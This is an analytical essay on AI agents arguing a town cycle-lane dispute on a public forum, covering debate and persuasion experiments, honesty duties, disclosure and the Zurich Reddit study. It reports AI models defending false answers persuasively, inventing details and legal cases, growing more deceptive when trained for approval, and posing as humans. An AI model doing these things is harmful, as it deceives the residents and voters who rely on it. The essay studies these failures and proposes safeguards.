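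*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that early tests had mixed results. Short debates did not improve judges' answers to reading-comprehension questions. Debate worked better when the debaters could read a source text that the judge could not see. In that setting, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models made weaker judges more accurate, and that more persuasive debaters helped the judges more. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that without a hidden text, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

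In the more successful tests, two equally able debaters defended opposite answers, one of them correct. They had a text to draw on and took turns, and the judge followed the exchange before deciding. Any of these conditions could be missing from the high street thread.

### What readers gain from a short debate

Carro and colleagues tested debate on human readers, using debates that did not depend on a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic passenger flight. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Both posted at the same time, so neither could answer the other within a round. Each reader picked a statement, read one debate and then picked again.

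Readers' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Other participants saw a single expert argue for one statement, either the true or the false one. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, but they became more confident. A resident who reads only the first long post in the thread is in much the same position as the second group.

The gain is encouraging but less solid than it looks. The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 readers. Guessing would have produced about 46, so the group started unusually low, and part of its improvement may have come from people who guessed both times and were luckier the second time. Guessing alone would produce 53 or more correct answers about 9 percent of the time. Readers had some sense of when the debate had helped them. In a larger pool of people who had read such debates, 61.3 percent of all answers were right, compared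 with 74.0 percent of answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

Some residents will not read the thread and will instead ask their own AI assistant who is right. The results for AI readers are worse. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but four other commercial models did not improve significantly, and a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The researchers also instructed some models to hold a false general belief about the topic. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, chose the right statement 13.1 percent of the time before the debate and 8.1 percent after it. An assistant that has adopted its user's opposition to the lane might similarly become more opposed after reading a good debate.

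Models that read arguments also respond to sheer length. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had one model try to change another's answer. It succeeded in 46.3 percent of attempts when it sent only its argument and in 65.8 percent when it also sent the reasoning it had written beforehand. Replacing that reasoning with meaningless padding of the same length gave 62.3 percent, and repeating the conclusion over and over gave 70.9 percent. The content still mattered somewhat, because a different model's reasoning on the same question lowered the rate to 32.4 percent. Zhao and colleagues did not test people, who would presumably notice the padding.

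### How much the truth helps a persuader

If lies are harder to defend, a persuader should do better with a true claim than with a false one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was right.

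In the fourth experiment, the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant. When the advisor and the participant being advised disagreed on the final question, human advisors won people over 65 percent of the time with a true answer and 33 percent with a false one. GPT-5 did so 78 percent of the time with a true answer and 63 percent with a false one. The gap between true and false answers was clear for humans and only marginal for GPT-5, but the two gaps did not differ significantly, so the experiment is weak evidence that truth helps models less. It does show that a model can defend a falsehood well, since GPT-5 persuaded people with false answers about as often as humans did with true ones.

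True claims had an advantage mainly when the listener was already confident. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations with models from all four experiments and estimated that the advantage was about 1 percentage point when the listener's initial confidence was 50 percent and about 17 points when it was 90 percent. Nearly all of the increase came from people who were confident and right, because they were hard to mislead. People who were confident and wrong were almost as easy to correct as people who were uncertain.

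This does little to help an undecided resident, because either agent could persuade her about equally well. She also can't rely on feeling sure, since 45 percent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong, partly because the researchers had chosen difficult questions.

The advantage also disappeared when the advisor only gave a hint stating which answer was correct. In the third experiment, among people who did not learn the right answers as they went along, models in conversation won 81 percent of disagreements when arguing for the truth and 48 percent when arguing for a falsehood. With hints, the figures were 25 and 32 percent. A hint contains no argument and gives the listener no chance to ask questions, so the comparison can't show whether the arguments or the chance to ask questions matters. A bystander gets the arguments but usually can't question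 the agents.

An agent's opinions, or the nearest thing it has to them, may also affect how well it argues. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models moral and opinion questions several times in different wordings, and kept the 145 on which each model answered consistently. The models then debated each other on both sides of these questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four won more often when they defended their earlier answer.

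The researchers took this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is hard. A simpler explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' opinions. In these debates it chose the same side of a given question 84.5 percent of the time, whichever models were arguing. If language models tend to favour the same answers, a debater defending its own answer would usually be defending the judge's too. The judge's decisions also did not match the ratings that another model, GPT-5, gave to individual arguments. GPT-5 rated the arguments that went against a debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

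On either explanation, Ana or Ben may be at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the street. If most models lean towards cycle lanes, Ben's agent has to argue against its default position. A model that judges or summarises the thread may lean the same way.

### What the agents' behaviour reveals

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, models conceded in 8.0 percent of conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 in which the answer was true. A concession was therefore excellent evidence that the answer was false. However, these concessions came from GPT-4.5. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, though these left out the questions on which GPT-4.5 had conceded most often. Concessions may also be less informative when several agents are arguing, since agents sometimes abandon right answers under pressure from a group.

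An agent's statement that it agrees with another is weak evidence that it has changed its position. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models debate 50 questions from international opinion surveys, with an instruction at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Friendly models said they strongly agreed with the previous speaker in 70.7 to 96.3 percent of replies, depending on the group, and hostile ones in 9.5 to 19.3 percent. Yet each model's last answer to the survey question matched its first in 92.2 to 96.6 percent of cases.

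So the operators' instructions can largely determine how close two agents seem to be. The warmth or bitterness of an exchange between Ana's and Ben's agents does not show whether the town is near a compromise or whether the facts are in dispute. More specific agreement was more informative. In debates between two models, a model that strongly agreed with a reply that leaned against its own view went on to change its answer every time in two of the three types of group, and 55 percent of the time in the third. Qian did not examine whether the debates improved the answers.

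### Training on an audience's approval

The hopeful argument depends on the better-supported side winning. But agents on a public forum win upvotes, which people can give to a post because it is vivid or flattering. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies what happens when developers train models to win an audience's approval. The title refers to competitive success that leaves a model less honest or less safe.

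The training began with a news article, a candidate's biography or a product description. A small model, either Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B, wrote two messages based on it, such as two social media posts about the article. Twenty simulated readers with different personas, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on both messages and chose one. In the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to reproduce the message that the majority preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the readers' comments, by minimising

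−log π(m | a) − λ Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)

where π is the probability that the model assigns to a text, a is the article, m₁ and m₂ are the two messages, m is the preferred one and tᵢ is the comment of reader i. The weight λ was 1. The first term teaches the model to write what wins, and the second teaches it what the readers think as they choose.

GPT-4o then compared new messages with their source material and flagged disinformation. The table shows the results of text feedback. A win rate of 50 percent means the simulated readers liked the trained model no better than the untrained one.

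| Model and task | Win rate against untrained version | Messages with disinformation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |

The first row shows the best-known result, a 7.5 percent gain in engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The share of false posts rose from about one in 60 to one in 21. El and Zou also pair a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation, but the two numbers come from different models. Llama gained 4.9 percent in votes, and its disinformation rose by 26.2 percent. Qwen, after the simpler training, gained 2.4 percent in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation.

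El and Zou looked at five kinds of undesirable content, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, in two models. Nine of the ten comparisons showed an increase, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and less often false, so gaining approval does not always involve more falsehood.

The audiences were simulated, and nobody checked whether human readers would also have preferred the posts with more disinformation, which is the most important question. The only test on people concerned sales, where they preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. The disinformation category is also broad, and one flagged post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article had reported at least 78. Still, the example suggests that a model could learn to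 make up details because readers prefer specific ones, without any intent to deceive.

### Persuasion and accuracy in experiments with people

Much larger experiments with human participants found a similar conflict. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain talk to one of 19 models about a political issue. The models tried to change their minds using one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Providing many facts and pieces of evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible.

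The researchers then checked 466,769 of the models' claims, mostly with a model that could search the web. Overall, 81 percent were accurate. But the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions tended to be less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

The number of claims makes this worse. In an average conversation, a model made 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16.0 percent, or about one, were inaccurate. In the most persuasive set-ups it made 22.1, of which 29.7 percent, or six to seven, were inaccurate. Refuting a lie may well be easier than defending one, but Ana's agent would need room to refute seven, and the resident would need the patience to read the refutations.

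Inaccuracy does not seem to make claims more persuasive, though. When the researchers told one model to make up its information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no detectable effect on persuasion beyond adding to the total number of claims. An agent that checked its facts might therefore lose little influence if it could still make as many points.

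Operators can make an agent more persuasive without giving it new instructions or retraining its model. In one condition of the experiment, the agent's model wrote at least twelve drafts of each reply, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Among the open models tested, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The company behind Ben's agent could do the same with the agent's forum replies, and Ben might not find out.

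These were private conversations in which nobody argued the other side. People who only read are also harder to persuade. GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. The effect on the residents is therefore probably smaller than these figures suggest, and a competent opponent may reduce it further.

Residents who join the thread themselves may be less persuasive than the agents, which can write more and reply faster. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems changed people's opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and had an average of eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters wrote 54 words per message, while the AI wrote 294 almost instantly. After coaching, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. When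 the researchers made the AI write about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before each reply, the difference was 0.0 points.

This is good evidence for limits on agents in forums that people also use. The experiment changed reply length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects. But whether a reply arrived in one second or ninety matters little to someone who reads the thread later, so a length limit is more likely to help them than a speed limit. It is also easier to enforce.

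### Giving the thread a better format

A forum can't recreate every condition of a successful debate. One side was right in the experiments, but in a forum both agents may be wrong about how the lane would affect trade, and no fact can settle whether a safer junction is worth forty parking spaces. The forum also can't make the agents equally skilled. In the 2025 debates by Carro and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 won more than 70 percent of the time against three other models, even though the models argued both sides of every question. If Ben can afford a stronger model than Ana, his agent may win for that reason alone.

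Equal turns are the easiest condition to provide. If the agents' thirty messages were as long as those of the unrestricted AI in the debater study, the residents would have nearly 9,000 words to read. The format that helped people in the 2026 experiment had at most 600 words. The agents could keep their long thread, and the forum could also ask them for three short rounds on one factual question, such as whether the lane would reduce shops' takings, and show those rounds at the top.

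The forum should publish both sides of a round at the same time. When the debaters in the 2025 study spoke one after the other, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing. That judge was a model, but later speakers also had more influence in the budget experiments by Anthis and colleagues. The drawback of simultaneous posting is that neither side can answer what the other writes in the last round. The forum could reduce the harm by barring new sources from that round, so an agent can't save its most doubtful study for the end.

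If agents linked to a source for every factual claim, residents would have something to check. None of these experiments tested links, but Jones and colleagues found that people need outside confirmation to learn whom to trust. Without it, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still talked people out of a confident, correct answer 48 percent of the time, not significantly different from the 38 percent for an assistant that had always been right. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the figures were 21 percent for the assistant that had been wrong and 67 percent for the one that had been right. Someone can tell residents within a day whether a cited survey contains the number an agent took from it, long before anyone can tell them how the lane will affect trade.

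Software could do much of this checking. In the 2025 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, automated accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. That is good enough to pick out claims for a person to examine, but not to label Ben's agent a liar automatically. The forum would also have to limit how many claims an agent may make per turn, since an agent with only a word limit might pack in as many as possible.

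A neutral summary is harder to get right, because a model would probably write it. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the model could favor the side that wrote more and repeated itself more. It would help to give the model equal amounts of text from each side, and to run it twice with the order of the sides reversed, keeping only what appears both times. The summary should not name a winner. It could list each factual disagreement with both claims and their sources, note any that one side left unanswered, and give each agent one sentence to object.

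The forum could also ask residents to record their own view before they see anyone else's. When Carro and colleagues combined the separate answers of small groups of readers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. Letting readers discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it. The majority-vote results come from reanalyzing data from the same participants, so they are not independent confirmation that debate works.

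A poll before and after the debate would show the town whether readers had changed their minds, but not whether they had moved closer to the truth. To measure that, the forum could first try the format on a question whose answer is now known, such as what happened to takings during the last roadworks. The readers would have to be people who don't already know the answer, perhaps from another town.

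## What does an agent owe to readers it does not represent?

Short rounds and linked sources make an agent's claims easier to check, but they don't settle what the agent may claim. Suppose Ana's agent looks for research on cycle lanes and trade, and finds ten studies of streets like the high street. Seven found no loss of trade and three found a loss. Posting only the seven would help Ana but mislead the residents, while posting all ten would give Ben's agent three sources to use against her.

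Courts have two roles for people who address listeners they do not represent. An advocate may choose which true things to present but may not lie, while a witness must tell the whole truth, including the parts that hurt the side that called them.

### The advocate and the witness

The advocate's selectiveness is tolerable because somebody else is arguing the other side. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts formalized this idea in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). In their model, the parties can hide information but can't misreport it. If their interests are opposed and each has all the evidence, then when one hides something, another has a reason to reveal it. Even a naive listener can then reach the same decision as a fully informed one.

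The high street thread may not meet those conditions. Ben's agent may never find some of the studies, and it can misreport them. A limit on sources can also mislead readers. Suppose the forum lets each agent cite three studies. Ana's agent picks three of the seven on its side, and Ben's agent cites all three on the other. The resident sees three studies on each side and concludes that the research is evenly split, although neither agent has written anything false. A limit on claims protects readers from a flood of them, but it makes such false balance more likely.

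The best precedent for an agent as a witness is the expert witness in English civil courts. Under the court rules, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the party who pays, and experts should consider facts that count against their opinions. An agent that followed these rules would post all ten studies. Ana could fairly ask why she needs such an agent. If Ben's agent did the same, the two agents would write nearly the same post, and neither would press the council about the school junction or the bakery's deliveries.

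A workable compromise would let the agent select evidence but require it to describe honestly what it selected from. The agent could write "these three studies found no loss of trade", but not "research shows no loss of trade", which would be a false summary. It could add one line saying that it found ten studies, seven of which supported its position. That line would weaken Ana's case little when most studies support her, but much more when they don't, which is also when the residents most need the information.

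### What the developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave. It distinguishes people whose instructions Claude should act on from people whose interests Claude should only take into account. If Ana's agent ran on Claude, Ana would be in the first group, and Ben and the residents in the second. In a negotiation, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests. Claude should be courteous to other people's agents if they are courteous too, but it doesn't have to follow their instructions and may treat a hostile one with suspicion.

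Anthropic treats honesty as part of being ethical, which should generally outweigh being helpful when the two conflict. So Ana's wish to win would not justify a lie. Askell and colleagues also rule out using true statements to create a false impression. But they exempt persuasive writing and arguing a side at a user's request, because Claude isn't sincerely asserting what it writes in those cases.

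That exemption makes sense in a private chat, where Ana knows that she ordered a one-sided essay. Whether it makes sense when her agent posts the essay on the town forum is much less clear, because the residents didn't order it and may take it as a sincere assessment. If the exemption depends on what the reader understands, the agent must make its role obvious before arguing as an advocate. If it depends only on what the user asked for, the residents have very little protection. One of Anthropic's stated reasons for strict honesty favours the first reading. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes the company's argument that as AI systems grow more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what they are told about the world.

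On October 29, 2026, OpenAI rebuilt its equivalent document, the Model Spec, around five values. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human values as well as instructions, so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Both values plausibly apply to the residents, but OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and the intent an agent follows most directly is its user's.

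Much therefore depends on which principles the user can override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that users can still explicitly override "user-level" principles, one of the weaker ranks in OpenAI's ordering. The rule against lying had that rank in the 2025 editions, and its wording protected the user from being misled, which is different from a user telling an agent to mislead somebody else. The red lines in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) protect outsiders by barring targeted or scaled manipulation and the erosion of participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz found them unchanged in the new edition. They would probably stop a company from running seven false shopkeepers, but one agent leaving out three studies is well short of that. The new edition also has a note against delegating to get round a prohibition, so Ana's agent could not hand a forbidden post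 to a helper agent.

Anthropic's closest examples are a translator and a negotiator, who both deal with somebody in the conversation. The town's residents mostly read without posting. There are many of them, the agent doesn't know them, and they are about to influence a vote. Neither company's general principles settle how much unfavourable evidence an agent owes such people, or whether it owes them more when nobody is arguing the other side. Askell and colleagues expect to give more detailed guidance on agents later.

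The documents also describe what the companies want, which isn't always what their models do. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. The best performer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 84 percent on Anthropic's principles. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent on OpenAI's, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation. Those models are now old, but political manipulation is the failure that would matter most in the high street case.

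### Duties that lawyers already have

Lawyers have long had to be loyal to their clients and truthful to others. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which nearly every US state has adopted in some form, a lawyer's duty to be truthful depends on the listener. A lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to an outsider, and a misleading half-truth can count as a false statement. But the lawyer generally has no duty to volunteer facts that would help the other side.

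A lawyer owes more to a court. The lawyer must correct a false statement made to it earlier, may not offer evidence known to be false, and must cite binding legal authority against the client if the opponent has not cited it. The lawyer can usually leave out facts that harm the client. But at a hearing where the other side is absent, the lawyer must disclose every material fact, favourable or not, because nobody else is there to supply it.

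That exception would work well in a forum. While Ben's agent is active in the thread, Ana's agent could let Ben's agent find the studies that support Ben's side. If Ben has no agent, or his agent has used up its replies, Ana's agent should mention the three unfavourable studies itself.

The Model Rules cover a situation much like the high street debate. A lawyer who speaks for a client at an official hearing of a municipal council must disclose that role and owes the council much of the candour owed to a court. The forum thread isn't an official hearing, but two councillors are reading it before they vote.

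The comparison has a serious weakness, because a resident reading the thread on Thursday can't make Ana's agent answer anything. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered truthfully that his company had once had one in Zurich, but he had also had a personal account in Geneva. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction, reasoning that the remedy for an evasive answer is a better follow-up question. The law could tolerate a misleading but true answer because a trained opponent was in the room and Bronston had to answer the opponent's questions.

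Courts also have discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents, and they can punish misconduct. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, the judge ordered copies, and later imposed a $5,000 fine on the two lawyers and their firm. If an agent invents a study on a forum, an opponent may look for it, but the agent has no licence to lose and no judge will order it to produce a copy.

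Agents should probably have a stricter duty than lawyers to disclose facts that anyone could look up, although one could argue that strict duties are pointless in the forum because only honest agents would keep them. A lawyer's permission to stay silent depends on safeguards that the forum doesn't have. Lawyers also stay silent largely to protect their clients' confidences, which don't include published studies. Ana's knee operation is confidential, so her agent should keep quiet about it, however relevant it might be to her views on cycling.

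### The case for a loyal agent

There is a good argument against giving agents duties to everybody. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) calls for agents that users control instead of agents that serve the large technology companies. Anthis and colleagues compare such an "agent advocate" to a personal lawyer, who works for one person's interests and so helps resist centralised power. Some proposals would go further and make agents fiduciaries, with a legal duty to put their users first.

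In the high street example, the argument is that requiring Ana's agent to argue the other side's case as well as hers would most hurt the people who already have the least help. A developer with plans for the street can hire a public relations firm that will readily leave out awkward studies, while Ana has a job and only an evening or two to spare.

A witness also has to decide what the whole truth includes, such as whether the study of a much larger city is relevant or whether a survey paid for by a bicycle maker counts. Ana's agent and most of the town's other agents would settle such questions with models trained by a few companies, whose ideas of relevance would then shape every side of every local argument. If the agents are openly partisan, residents can at least judge relevance themselves. Ana will also tell her agent less if she suspects that it will use what she says against her,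 and it will then represent her worse.

Finally, Ana could write a one-sided post herself. Neighbours often do, and few people think this wrongs the town. It seems odd that she should lose this freedom by asking an agent to help her write it.

These are strong reasons for letting an agent take sides, keep confidences and choose its emphasis. They don't justify lying, since Ana has no right to lie to her neighbours either. The comparison with her own posts is also weaker than it looks. She would write two or three posts, under her own name, among people who will remember them. Her agent can answer every doubtful resident within a minute, all night, and search the literature for each reply. It has also read the studies it leaves out, whereas a neighbour who leaves out a study has usually never heard of it.

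The danger that worries Kapoor and colleagues is also more pressing for Ben, who rents his agent. If the company behind the agent also sells software to a parking firm, it may instruct the agent to favour the parking firm over Ben. A duty of loyalty would protect him from that, and it is compatible with a duty not to deceive the residents.

### Five acts on the high street

The two models agree about the worst things Ana's agent could do and disagree about the rest.

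| What Ana's agent does | Advocate | Witness |
|---|---|---|
| States that trade rose 12 percent on a nearby street, a figure it made up | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Writes "I have cycled this street for years" | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Writes "I came to this thread undecided" | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Cites the favourable studies and leaves out the three others | Allowed, if it doesn't imply that there are no others | Forbidden |
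| Warns that a child could die at the school junction | Allowed, if the danger is real | Allowed, with the size of the risk |

Nobody defends the made-up figure, but people can disagree about why it is a violation. The lawyers' rule covers statements that the speaker *knows* to be false. A language model can mislead the resident with a wrong number without anything resembling intent. A better rule for agents would make it a breach to state any figure without first looking it up, even if the figure turns out to be right. Some would find this too strict for a remark such as "most people here drive", which a human would make without a source.

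The invented cycling is a false claim that readers cannot check against any other source, because it is testimony. Lawyers at trial may not assert personal knowledge of the facts in dispute unless they are testifying as witnesses, and the same rule would suit agents. Ana's agent could write, "Ana tells me she has cycled here for six years", if she did tell it that. Whether the rule should cover ghostwriting is disputed. Politicians read out speeches that others wrote in the first person, and few people object. If Ana reads the post and publishes it under her own name, "I" means Ana and she answers for it. If the agent posts it overnight under its own account, "I" means the agent, which has never cycled.

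Feigned doubt works by making an advocate look like a convert. It is harder to judge than the other lies because, as Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues stress, even an agent's private statements don't reveal its real doubts. The agent's instructions settle the matter more simply, because an agent whose owner told it to support the lane did not arrive undecided. Trial lawyers avoid this problem because they are not allowed to state a personal opinion on the justice of their cause. An agent could likewise write "Ana supports the lane" and leave out its own convictions. Readers will disagree about whether polite phrases such as "I may be wrong, but" are harmless manners or false modesty.

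People disagree most about the omitted studies. On the traditional view, misleading someone is less bad than lying, because the listener draws the false conclusion and could have asked another question. The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading is not in general morally better. Even on the traditional view, the excuse is weak when most readers never get to ask. If a resident asks whether any study found a loss of trade, the agent must answer truthfully or openly decline. It would be lying if it said "none that I know of."

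Operators can also tell an agent to leave something out. Askell and colleagues would have Claude follow an airline's instruction not to discuss the weather, since a business could have a legitimate reason for it, but they give operators less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm rises. The company behind Ben's agent might forbid it to discuss council research. An honest agent could obey by not discussing the research, but it could not then claim to have reviewed the evidence.

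An appeal to fear can be honest. If a car badly injured a child at the junction in 2019, residents should hear about it, and it ought to worry them. Anthropic's standard for Claude allows appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. "A child will die if you vote no" doesn't meet that standard, because nobody knows whether it is true. The two models differ over whether the agent must add that this was the only serious injury there in ten years. Some people would insist on the number, because one vivid case makes a danger seem more common than it is. Others would answer that numbers can make readers overlook the injured child, and that residents who want them can ask. Both groups should object if the agent looks up which residents have young children and writes a separate warning for each, which is close to the targeted manipulation that OpenAI's red lines exclude.

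### Does honesty disarm the honest side?

Ana might accept all of this and still ask why her agent should keep to it while Ben's agent makes up figures that each take a second to write and may take several paragraphs to refute.

The evidence suggests that an agent loses less by avoiding false claims than Ana fears. Invented facts did no better than honest ones in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and neither did exaggerated demands in the main budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues. But these results are averages, and Ana worries about cases where the truth is unhelpful. In those cases a capable liar has a real advantage, as GPT-5 showed when it defended false answers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Models trained on an audience's approval may also become more deceptive without anyone asking them to.

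Whether volunteering the three unfavourable studies hurts Ana's case depends on how her agent does it. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe (1999) combined many experiments on whether persuaders should mention opposing arguments. Messages that mentioned an opposing argument were more persuasive than messages that ignored it if they refuted it, and less persuasive if they didn't. If Ana's agent can show that the three streets lost trade because of long roadworks, mentioning the studies should help her. If it has no answer, mentioning them will make her case somewhat less persuasive, and the residents will have learned that it has a weak point.

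Ana's agent owes honesty to the residents, so even if Ana and Ben agreed that each agent would stay honest only as long as the other did, a lie by Ben's agent wouldn't release hers from that duty. Lawyers don't gain permission to mislead a court when their opponents do it. A conditional rule would also be easy to abuse, because each agent could treat the other's first error as a lie. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to fixed rules, but they make an exception where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. That exception applies here, because somebody could get an agent with a conditional rule to lie by convincing it that the other side lied first.

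A bargain is more reasonable for unfavourable evidence, where the advocate has some discretion. The forum could ask each agent to submit the strongest source it found against its own side, and publish both at the same time so that neither gains by waiting. An agent could still submit a weak source, but its opponent could point to a stronger study and ask why it wasn't chosen.

An honest agent is at the greatest disadvantage just before a deadline. If Ben's agent posts an invented figure an hour before the councillors vote, even a perfect refutation may arrive too late. Ana's agent can still write a truthful reply in under a minute, saying that the figure has no source and that a search for one found nothing. It doesn't need to know the true figure to say this.

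## What should an agent disclose, and does disclosure work?

Ana's agent can cite every study carefully and still leave residents unsure who is writing. They may mistake it for a neighbour, or they may know it is an agent but not that Ana sent it and told it which side to take. A disclosure can cover at least six different facts.

| What the agent discloses | What a resident can infer | What she still can't tell |
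|---|---|---|
| It is an AI | The writer has never cycled down the street | Whose interests it serves |
| Its principal | Who gains if the argument succeeds | Whether the principal has read the post |
| Its operator | Who wrote the standing instructions and can switch it off | What the instructions are |
| Its model | Which other agents may share its mistakes | Which side it has to argue |
| Its assigned position | Whether its conclusion counts as evidence | Whether its sources are sound |
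| Other accounts under the same control | How many separate voices the thread contains | Whether those voices are right |

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) want regulators to have similar information. They define visibility as knowing where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and argue that nobody can hold the right people responsible without it.

The assigned position matters most to a resident weighing the argument. Ana's agent will argue for the lane whether the lane is good or bad, so only its sources should change the resident's mind. The agent's verdict would also be evidence if it had read the research before choosing a side. A resident who assumes it did will give the verdict too much weight, even if every sentence in the post is true.

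### The shibboleth rule

The best-known proposal, Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021), starts with the first row of the table. A shibboleth is a word that reveals which group a speaker belongs to. Under the proposed rule, every autonomous AI would identify itself as one whenever a person or another agent asks. It would answer with a cryptographic token, a piece of data that others can check. The token would also identify the product and, if the agent learns from its surroundings, include a fingerprint of its ownership and training history.

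The proposal, by seven Stanford researchers, was largely about conversations such as phone calls. Its main example was Google's booking assistant Duplex, which claimed Irish heritage and denied being a robot when the New York Times tested it in 2019. The researchers argued that people are bad at spotting a machine but adjust well once they know they are dealing with one.

Someone on the phone can ask whether they are talking to an AI. But most residents who read the high street thread will never post in it, and those who see the agent's post in a screenshot have nobody to ask. A forum therefore needs a label on every post an agent makes, from the start, with the duty to answer truthfully as a backstop. The Stanford researchers left open whether some agents should identify themselves unprompted, and wondered whether a crisis counsellor might help people more if they believed it was human.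 Even if so, an agent arguing about parking spaces has no comparable reason to withhold that it is an AI.

They also foresaw people posing as bots to escape blame. Ben could write an insult himself, post it under his agent's label and say the software did it. The proposal includes a token because, with a label anyone can type, bots can pose as people and people as bots.

Without labels, readers are bad at guessing whether they are dealing with an AI. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people played a game in which partners described things to each other. Only 12 percent of those paired with GPT-5 under its default prompt thought it was human. When a second prompt told the model to use analogies and keep its descriptions short, the share rose to 59 percent, compared with 84 percent for real human partners. Those instructions were about style, so an operator who just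 wants brisker posts could end up with an agent that readers take for a person.

People suffer from the uncertainty too. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), only 64 percent of participants who received advice from another human believed it came from one. If Ben writes his own post about the bakery, some of his neighbours may dismiss it as a bot's.

### The Zurich experiment

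Researchers at the University of Zurich tested undisclosed AI on r/changemyview, a Reddit community of almost four million users, even though the forum prohibited it. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind, even partly.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' accounts replied to such posts with comments written by language models. According to the team's anonymous summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions. In the generic version, the models received only the post. In the personalised version, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The "community aligned" version used a copy of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas.

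For each post, the software wrote sixteen drafts, and a model chose among them in a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winner, usually after about fifteen minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment, so these accounts were less independent than Ana's agent, but readers could not see that difference.

Personalised comments won a delta 18.0 percent of the time, generic ones 16.8 percent and community-aligned ones 9.0 percent, while human comments won one 2.7 percent of the time. Profiling the posters thus made almost no measurable difference compared with generic comments, though it later caused some of the strongest objections.

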